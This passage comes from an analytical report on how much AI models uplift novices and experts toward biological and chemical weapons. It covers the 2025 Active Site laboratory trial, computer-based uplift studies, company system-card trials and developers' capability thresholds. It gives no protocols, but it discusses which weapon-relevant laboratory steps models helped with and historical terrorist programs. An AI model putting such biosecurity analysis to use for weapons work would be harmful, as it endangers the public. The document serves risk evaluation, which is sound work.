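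The experiment used three people with a laboratory's help, while the historical programs employed hundreds or thousands whose work had to fit together. The experiment therefore left out most of what Revill and Jefferson call communal tacit knowledge. The designers did have some tacit knowledge, because a doctorate in experimental physics teaches people how to approach an unfamiliar problem and when to doubt a result, but they lacked experience specific to weapons.

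MacKenzie and Spinardi say that tacit knowledge matters for design as well as manufacture. The experiment is evidence against a strong version of that claim, at least for a first, fairly simple weapon. Eby and Germain's criticism, however, gives the claim some support. The designers produced a credible device but were too confident in its yield, and knowing how far to trust such a prediction is the kind of judgement that experienced designers say they gain from tests.

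Frank would probably have accepted much of the sociologists' argument. He told officials that people after the war had imagined a secret that one country could pass to another on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

### Two questions for any uplift study

The three physicists represented the design team of a small nation, with a government and support staff behind it. They were a poor guide to al-Qaeda, whose second recruit for its anthrax program had a bachelor's degree. After the 2001 attacks, Selden was asked whether terrorists could build a nuclear weapon. He thought it was possible, but only for a group with technical skill and "a lot of resources".

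The Nth Country Experiment tested only the part of the task that could be done on paper, the design, and the Livermore laboratory said so from the start. Many computer-based tests of AI also stop before any practical work begins, but the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices went further.

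## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves molecular biology in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Unlike the Livermore physicists, they had to do practical work as well as plan it. The trial also had a comparison group, so it could estimate uplift as well as a baseline. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026.

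By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. According to METR, one OpenAI model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice with such a model could do laboratory work that they could not do without it.

### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed a "core sequence" that stood in for making a virus from its genetic code: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

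The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. The trial therefore measured how much the models could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had publicly registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

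The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

### The results

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

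AI did better on most of the individual tasks.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up (measuring liquids) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 4 points |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | −3 points |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 6 points |
| Extension (measuring RNA) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 4 points |
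| Whole core sequence | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | −1 point |

The results again rank differently by ratio than by absolute gain. AI appears most useful for measuring RNA by ratio, although only three more people succeeded at that task in the AI group than in the internet group. The ratio was lower for cell culture, but eleven more people succeeded in the AI group.

Cell culture provides the best evidence that AI helped. The success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one of them would show an apparent benefit by chance.

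Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability, and estimated how much AI would help a novice with another task of the same kind. The estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore that AI would make success about 40% more likely, but the data are also compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

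The trial showed no sign that modest help at each stage multiplied into a large effect on the whole, as it could in the hypothetical five-stage program in the discussion of Aum Shinrikyo. The ratio estimated with the same model was 1.32 for the whole core sequence, slightly below the estimate for a single typical task, though both estimates are very uncertain.

The researchers also divided the main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, in a second statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This could matter outside a trial, because a determined person who had got most of the way could continue past the eight weeks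 at which the participants had to stop.

### What so few successes can rule out

When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than any of them had expected.

Low success rates make a difference between groups harder to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, 73% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, and the AI group would have been ahead if two more of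 its members had finished.

The trial is more informative about large effects. Its 95% interval for the absolute gain runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, well below the 15-point gain that forecasters predicted. METR's author reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results, which seems reasonable for the models of mid-2025. But a gain of 7 points would have doubled the novices' success rate, so the trial does not rule out an uplift large enough to matter.

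In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the task was instead too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, and with groups this small, one person's luck changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

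The pilot's more useful contribution is its advice on study design. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that "uplift" becomes clearer once researchers have described the actor, including the actor's motives and resources. For example, researchers studying a lone, unsophisticated attacker should not give participants expensive equipment that such an attacker would not have.

### Whom the participants stand for

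By that standard, Active Site's participants are a mixed case. The researchers recruited them around Boston and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates (81%), and half came from the biological sciences. On a survey that scored laboratory experience from 0 to 30, they averaged about 5. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. They were able, educated beginners, probably near the top of the class of lone novices.

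The trial removed several obstacles that a real lone novice would face. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, paid the participants by the hour, told them what to aim for and tested what they made. Aum's biologists, by contrast, never reliably knew what they had made, and al-Qaeda may never have had a working laboratory. The participants also didn't need to work in secret. In the earlier table's terms, they had a novice's skill and organisation but the access of a trained individual with an employer. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a complete project alone.

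Other rules made the work harder than it might be in real life. Participants could not work in a team, ask a person for technical help, or study the subject outside the sessions. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A novice outside the trial could take an evening class or ask a friend who had studied biology. These rules applied equally to both groups, but they may have affected the measured uplift, since someone who can ask a human expert needs an AI model less.

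The ban on teamwork also limits what the trial can show about organised groups. Participants had no superior who could overrule them, as Aum's leaders overruled their chemist. They also could not draw on colleagues' knowledge, so the trial could not measure whether AI makes up for the lack of a team or helps a team work better.

For cell culture, the only main task with enough successes, the researchers tested whether the benefit of AI depended on prior experience in biology. They found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.27). However, the entry rules had excluded everyone with substantial experience, and 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on the 30-point survey. The test therefore compared novices with slightly more experienced novices, and its result is not evidence that AI helps novices and experts equally.

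The estimate behind that P value is also imprecise. It suggests that AI helped the more experienced participants somewhat less, but the interval ranges from a much smaller benefit to a moderately larger one, so citing the trial as evidence that uplift falls with experience would be just as wrong.

Novices who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, while those in the AI group had about 1.8 times the odds. General ability thus mattered about as much as access to AI, even within this narrow group. A trial with less able novices might have produced a different baseline and perhaps a different uplift.

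Skill at using AI is harder to assess. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. METR's author thinks the trial may therefore have underestimated what the models could do for a practised user. However, people who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often. That could mean extra use brings little benefit, or that people who were stuck asked more questions.

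### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Molecular cloning was the only task at which the AI group did worse. This is odd because participants first had to choose the right components from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer and without laboratory skill. An AI model ought to have been especially useful for that step.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of what had gone wrong, titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's conversations with the models and the participants' laboratory notebooks.

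In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56, or 21%, succeeded at the task. Most people seemed to have known what to use but failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

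| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% | 41% |
| Failed despite the right choices | 44 | 17 |
| Failed after a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |

The last two rows show how the explanation for the failures changed. In the original count, 44 of the 48 people who failed had made the right choices, so most failures seemed to come from the practical work. In the recount, only 17 had made the right choices, and the other 31 would have failed even with perfect technique.

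Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on success at the practical stage. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and some of the 31 might have failed in the laboratory even with the right components. Most of the people who chose correctly still failed, so the recount does not show that practical skill was unimportant.

Some wrong choices were partly due to the novices' lack of training. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 performed poorly on badly written questions. A novice is more likely to write such a question and less likely to notice that the answer is wrong. Someone with training might have asked a better question, spotted the mistake or made the choice without help.

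Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences in the trial, and that they handle poor questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Better advice does not always lead to better results in the laboratory, but the recount gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would have been 32%, against 18% for the internet group, which would turn a small loss into a gain of 14 percentage points. This estimate is generous for the reasons above, and it covers only one of the three tasks.

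A correction of this kind would help novices a lot, because they had followed bad advice without knowing it was bad, but it would do almost nothing for a specialist who would have made the right choice anyway. The result of a novice trial can therefore change quickly between model generations while the same improvement barely changes a specialist's uplift.

### Does tacit knowledge stop novices?

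Many people read the trial's main result as support for the view that novices' lack of tacit knowledge protects the world from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that expertise spreads mainly when people work together, and argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users without a grounding in the subject cannot judge a model's advice. Olvera likewise argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

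Jia and colleagues reply in their October 2026 essay that sceptics treat very different abilities as a single obstacle. They say beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things open to high-school students. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

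The numbers of graduates and competitors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sceptics are arguing about people who have no help. These figures show how many people can learn with help, since students have teachers and competition teams usually have mentors.

The trial offers better evidence for Jia and colleagues' view. In the internet group, 55% of participants succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or an AI model. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Video may convey some of what text cannot, so knowledge that is hard to write down may still be fairly easy to pass on to a stranger.

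Sceptics can also cite this trial, since about 94% of the participants did not complete the core sequence despite having an equipped laboratory and eight weeks. The reanalysis also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about judgement, since 27 people took a wrong combination into the laboratory. But this support depends on how often the models are wrong, because a novice who cannot tell good advice from bad will have much less trouble when nearly all of it is good.

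Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue, in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills. But Aum succeeded in chemistry while failing in biology, so a chemistry case is weaker evidence of how hard a novice would find biological work.

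SecureBio published both the October essay and the November reanalysis, and Nelly Mak is an author of both, so they are not independent opinions. The reanalysis is stronger because it relies on records of what people did. The essay argues that basic practical skills are easier to learn than sceptics think, but the reanalysis shows that many people failed before those skills could make a difference.

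The two sides disagree most about what a dangerous project requires. The participants' success at cell culture is worrying if basic technique is enough. If the project requires judgement, many stages that fit together and a team that shares its knowledge, success at separate tasks is only a small part of what it requires. The trial's results cannot resolve this disagreement, because its participants worked alone on harmless, separate tasks. Researchers also cannot have novices attempt a dangerous project to find out.

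It is easier to find out what AI does for people with more experience. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, who the actor is, what they can already do, and how well they can absorb new knowledge. Results on computer-based tasks can differ greatly from those in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that AI enabled novices to outperform even experts on such tasks. Working scientists seem to notice a similar gap. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This finding concerns how researchers use AI and does not come from a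 randomised comparison.

In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange argues that the real danger comes from actors in the middle of the skill range, but that most studies test novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests extending the trial's method to people with other levels of skill, such as doctoral students.

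METR's author puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and says a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to further trials than money. Four people worked on this trial for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year. Adding a model is fairly simple once the participants are in place. Adding a group of doctoral students would be harder, but it would directly test whether uplift differs between novices and trained people.

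## Computer-based studies of novices and experts

Computer-based studies cost far less than laboratory studies, so researchers have used them to test a wider range of people, including novices, students, scientists with doctorates and small teams. Participants did no practical work, so the studies measure how well people can find, judge and write down information.

### Novices with several models at once

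In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, published a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (This Zhang is not the author of the actor taxonomy.) The participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology questions and tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several AI models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers.

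The 57 people fell into two groups. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without models. Most questions had a limit of 90 minutes, and the 13-hour limit the study is known for applied only to the longest task.

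According to the study's summary, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate, a gain of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, and a much clearer one than Active Site found in the laboratory with models of the same generation.

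The effect also varied widely between tasks. On a virology test, models raised the novices' average score from 5% to 28%. On the longest task, the novices with models did slightly worse (53% against 58%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone who attempted that task received the most important scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding explicit knowledge. But the instructions for the longest task were accidentally missing a section, so its result is weak evidence either way.

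The written test results come from ten people. Switching participants between conditions helps cancel out differences in their ability, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were novices in biology but not with AI. Many of Active Site's participants, by contrast, made little use of the models they had.

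Novices who said they were 100% confident in an answer were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% of the time without them. Models therefore improved their judgement somewhat, but someone acting on those answers would still have been wrong more often than right.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They got this figure from an automated analysis of participants' comments, which counted silence as a lack of difficulty. The same analysis recorded refusals by AI models for 22% of participants in the condition without models, so its percentages are rough.

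### Experts as a yardstick

For four of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices using models beat these experts on three of the four. This comparison is incomplete, as the virology test shows.

| Virology test | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 28% |
| Experts | 22% | Not tested |

Uplift for experts would be the difference between the two figures in the bottom row, but the study has only one of them. Experts with models would have gained 6 percentage points if they had scored 28%, and 28 points if they had scored 50%, compared with the novices' 23. The study is compatible with both outcomes, so it cannot show which class gains more.

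The expert baseline may also slightly understate what experts can do, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had up to 90. Extra time did little for novices without models, who scored only 5%, but it might have helped experts, who know what to look for. Even with less time, the experts outscored novices with models on the molecular biology test, 33% to 25%.

### When the model does better alone

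Models often scored higher alone than novices did with a model's help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone reached 49%, while novices with access to it scored 25%. This was partly because novices did not know which answers to trust. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

One set of short-answer questions produced the opposite result. Novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions published online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early.

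Zhang and colleagues therefore measured less uplift than the models could already have provided. Uplift could rise without any new model, as people learn to use the existing ones better. Other kinds of users may also benefit from more or less of the help available.

Models have also improved since then. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% by itself on SecureBio's virology test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safety report published with the model. A novice and an expert who both simply passed on that model's answers would get the same score.

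| Virology test | Internet only | Passing on the model's answers | Risk ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 56% | 11 | 51 points |
| Expert | 22% | 56% | 2.5 | 34 points |

The novice's risk ratio is more than four times the expert's, and the novice's absolute gain is 50% larger, although both end with the same score.

Skill would probably still matter in practice, because a test gives every user the right question, while someone running a project has to work out what to ask. The Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment described this as a major part of their problem.

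### Two tests that separated people by skill

In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a test with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students. Within each class, some participants used only the internet and others also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Each class therefore had its own baseline, whereas Zhang and colleagues' design has none for experts.

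| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. But taken at face value, the experts' accuracy rose three and a half times as much as the students', contrary to the usual expectation that novices gain most. Averaging the two classes would give a gain of about 0.57, more than twice the students' gain and well below the experts'.

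However, the two classes used different models. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 without the usual safeguards. Some of the difference may therefore come from the experts' freer access to answers. OpenAI again tested both experts and novices for its next model, GPT-4o, and rated the biological risk as low.

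Meta ran a similarly structured test for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It formed pairs of low-skill participants, who had no formal training, and pairs of moderate-skill participants, who had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each pair had six hours to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Llama 3 model. Meta found no significant uplift. It did not publish the number of participants or separate figures for the two skill levels, so outsiders cannot tell whether one class gained more than the other.

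### Teams and contractors

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that tested groups instead of individuals. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups and planned attacks on paper. The participants ranged from novices to experts. Some teams had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two language models. Experts judged how workable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

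A mixed team is a reasonable stand-in for a small organised group, since real groups also contain people with different skills. But the result cannot show which members the models helped. The models had their ordinary safeguards, and refusals hindered the teams, so the exercise measured how much the public versions of early models would help such a group. With twelve teams, it could have detected only a large effect.

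The best-known company result is the 2.53-fold uplift that Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports for Claude Opus 4. It comes from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the design. Anthropic hired eight to ten people for each group through the contracting firms Sepal AI and Mercor. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards.

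Zhang and colleagues call this trial a novice study, but the participants came through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply people with many kinds of expertise. Without knowing the participants' backgrounds, a reader cannot tell what baseline the 2.53-fold increase starts from, or compare it with a figure for people of known skill. The scores also grade written plans, and a plan that earns 2.53 times as many points is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work.

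The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered, including OpenAI and Meta. It presumably left out their 2024 tests because those tests involved older models.

### Scientists with doctorates in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain the best evidence so far about trained people. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with doctoral-level biologists who had no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Graders scored the plans out of 96 points and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made a plan fail.

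Six people worked with only the internet, ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group earned about 64% of the available points, significantly more than the internet-only group's 37%. The absolute gain is 27 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 1.7 if we treat points like successes. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five runs without a human, so even these trained people added little or nothing to its performance on average.

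Small groups make such figures unstable. In an earlier trial with a different timetable, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the ten who later used the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported a 1.97-fold uplift from the Opus 4.5 trial. That is about a fifth lower than the 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that doctorates reduce uplift.

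No participant produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two critical failures. This matters for comparing classes because uplift is defined in terms of success, and a better score does not always bring success closer in practice. Suppose a model cuts a novice's critical failures from fifteen to eight and a specialist's from two to none. A trial that reports average scores would rank the novice's uplift higher, even though only the specialist now has a plan that might work.

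Anthropic also ran what it called an uplift trial of more open-ended planning, with ten doctoral-level biologists. Graders could judge how useful Mythos Preview seemed. But all ten biologists had the model and the card reports no comparison group without it, so nobody could measure its effect on the results.

In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists with doctorates who used Claude Mythos 5 against three who had only the internet. It reported significant uplift, though one unusually strong or weak chemist could have greatly shifted the internet-only group's average. In another trial, five teams used the model, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps, and the system card mentions no teams working without the model.

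### Do specialists or generalists gain more?

The Mythos 5 card also describes an exercise on a beneficial problem, protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner who was expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

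For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the exercise with two specialist and three generalist pairs. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Specialists would probably have done much better than generalists without AI, so the generalists probably gained more from it. Neither exercise included pairs working without AI to confirm this, and few people outside such exercises have a dedicated AI expert working with them.

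Other evidence in the same cards is less consistent. Several of the experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview concluded that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Anthropic found, however, that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. A likely explanation, given in Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1, is that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward.

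These findings can all be true. People who know little may gain the most points because a model fills larger gaps in their knowledge, while people who know more still end up with better plans because they reject the model's mistakes. An evaluator would look at the rise in scores to see who improves most, and at the final plans to judge who might succeed.

These studies still involve few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings, agrees with the company's overall conclusion but estimates that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model's help with chemistry. According to Anthropic, one gave it zero and the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of this evidence.

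### Which actors the studies represent

The last column below gives the class or description that the researchers themselves or later writers have attached to each result.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Task | Class it can speak for | Class it is cited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet only, for each class | Questions | Trained individuals, and students separately | Attackers in general |
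| RAND, 2024 | 12 mixed teams of three | Internet only | Written plans | Small organised groups | Attackers in general, or novices |
| Meta, 2024 | Low-skill and moderate-skill pairs, number unpublished | Internet only | Written plans | Pairs of novices and of partly trained people, but only combined | Both levels together |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Internet only | Written plans | Unclear without their backgrounds | Novices |
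| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only, plus experts' scores | Questions and coding | Educated novices, some used to AI | Novices who match or surpass experts |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists at doctoral level | Internet only | Written plans | Trained individuals without weapons experience | "Human experts" |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10 chemists with doctorates | Internet only | Written plans | Trained individuals without weapons experience | "Non-experts" |
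| Anthropic, exercises with Mythos 5 and 5.1 | 11 biologists, each with an AI expert | None without AI | Research plans | Trained people with skilled help | Generalists who can replace specialists |

Most of these studies keep classes of actor distinct by design. OpenAI and Meta separated people by skill, and Zhang and colleagues set out to test only novices. RAND mixed skill levels within teams, which suits a study of groups. A more common weakness is a missing comparison group. Zhang and colleagues' study had no experts using models, and Anthropic's exercises had no teams working without them.

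Anthropic chose its labels less carefully. Its April card calls the PhD biologists in its trial "human experts", while its June card calls an exercise with PhD chemists "non-expert". Both labels are defensible, because the participants had advanced training but no weapons experience, which makes them sub-experts in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme. But a reader who compared expert uplift in one card with non-expert uplift in the other would be comparing people with much the same level of training.

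Most of the pooling happens when people summarise or quote the results. DailyAI says that, according to RAND, a language model would give "you" roughly the same information as the internet, without specifying who "you" are. The title of a forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, presents an inconclusive test of written answers as a finding about terrorist attacks. Both treat a result for particular people using early models as a result for everyone.

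Zhang and colleagues include RAND's study of mixed teams among work on whether AI lowers barriers for novices. They also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge, but their participants did no practical work, and they say that whether this holds in the laboratory is an open question.

OpenAI's 2024 test is still the only one in the table that published separate gains for two skill levels, each measured against its own internet-only group. Repeating it with a 2026 model, and giving both classes the same version, would show directly whether experts or novices gain more on written work. Instead, the biology part of the GPT-6 Astra card relies mainly on questions that the model answers alone, with one set as a proxy for help to novices and another for help to experts. Both sets measure the model's ability, not how much a novice or an expert would gain from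 using it.

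## How developers' thresholds and safeguards divide actors

The largest AI developers already distinguish between actors in their safety policies. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a threshold usually specifies who the model would help and what it would help them do.

Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its June 2026 system card. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel one.

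OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which classifies actors by resources instead of skill. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for less severe harm by the same actors.

| Level | Actor named | What the model would help with |
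|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "A well-resourced team" without a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons that could cause catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Known biological or chemical threats |
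| OpenAI, Critical | "An expert", or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | A highly dangerous novel threat or, if the model works alone, a known or novel one |
| Google, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks causing severe harm |

OpenAI may release a model that reaches its High level once it has adequate safeguards, but it must stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected its next models to reach High and described the danger as "novice uplift". In July 2026, a Google DeepMind vice president said the company's models had not reached the critical level (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

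The beginners in these definitions have some training. Yazid Sufaat, al-Qaeda's second recruit for its anthrax program, had a bachelor's degree and would have counted as a beginner under both CB-1 and High.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds pair beginners with known weapons and experts with novel ones. Many of the historical actors fit neither pairing. Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo used people with scientific training to make known weapons, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had worked on anthrax for two decades. Trained people catch more of a model's mistakes, so they might gain a good deal from a model that is still too unreliable to help a beginner. The lower threshold, set for beginners, might therefore miss this help, although a developer could argue that any model good enough to help a beginner would help a trained person too.

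Google's wording avoids this gap, because a trained person with modest funds is still a low-resourced actor. However, it puts everyone from a lone beginner to a moderately funded group in one category, and a model might help the group well before it helped the beginner.

### Why no threshold names a state

None of the six definitions mentions a state. A government laboratory could count as the well-resourced team in Anthropic's definition, and the expert in OpenAI's could work for a ministry. But OpenAI describes the risk behind its High level as terrorism by non-state actors, and Google mentions state actors only when discussing cyberattacks.

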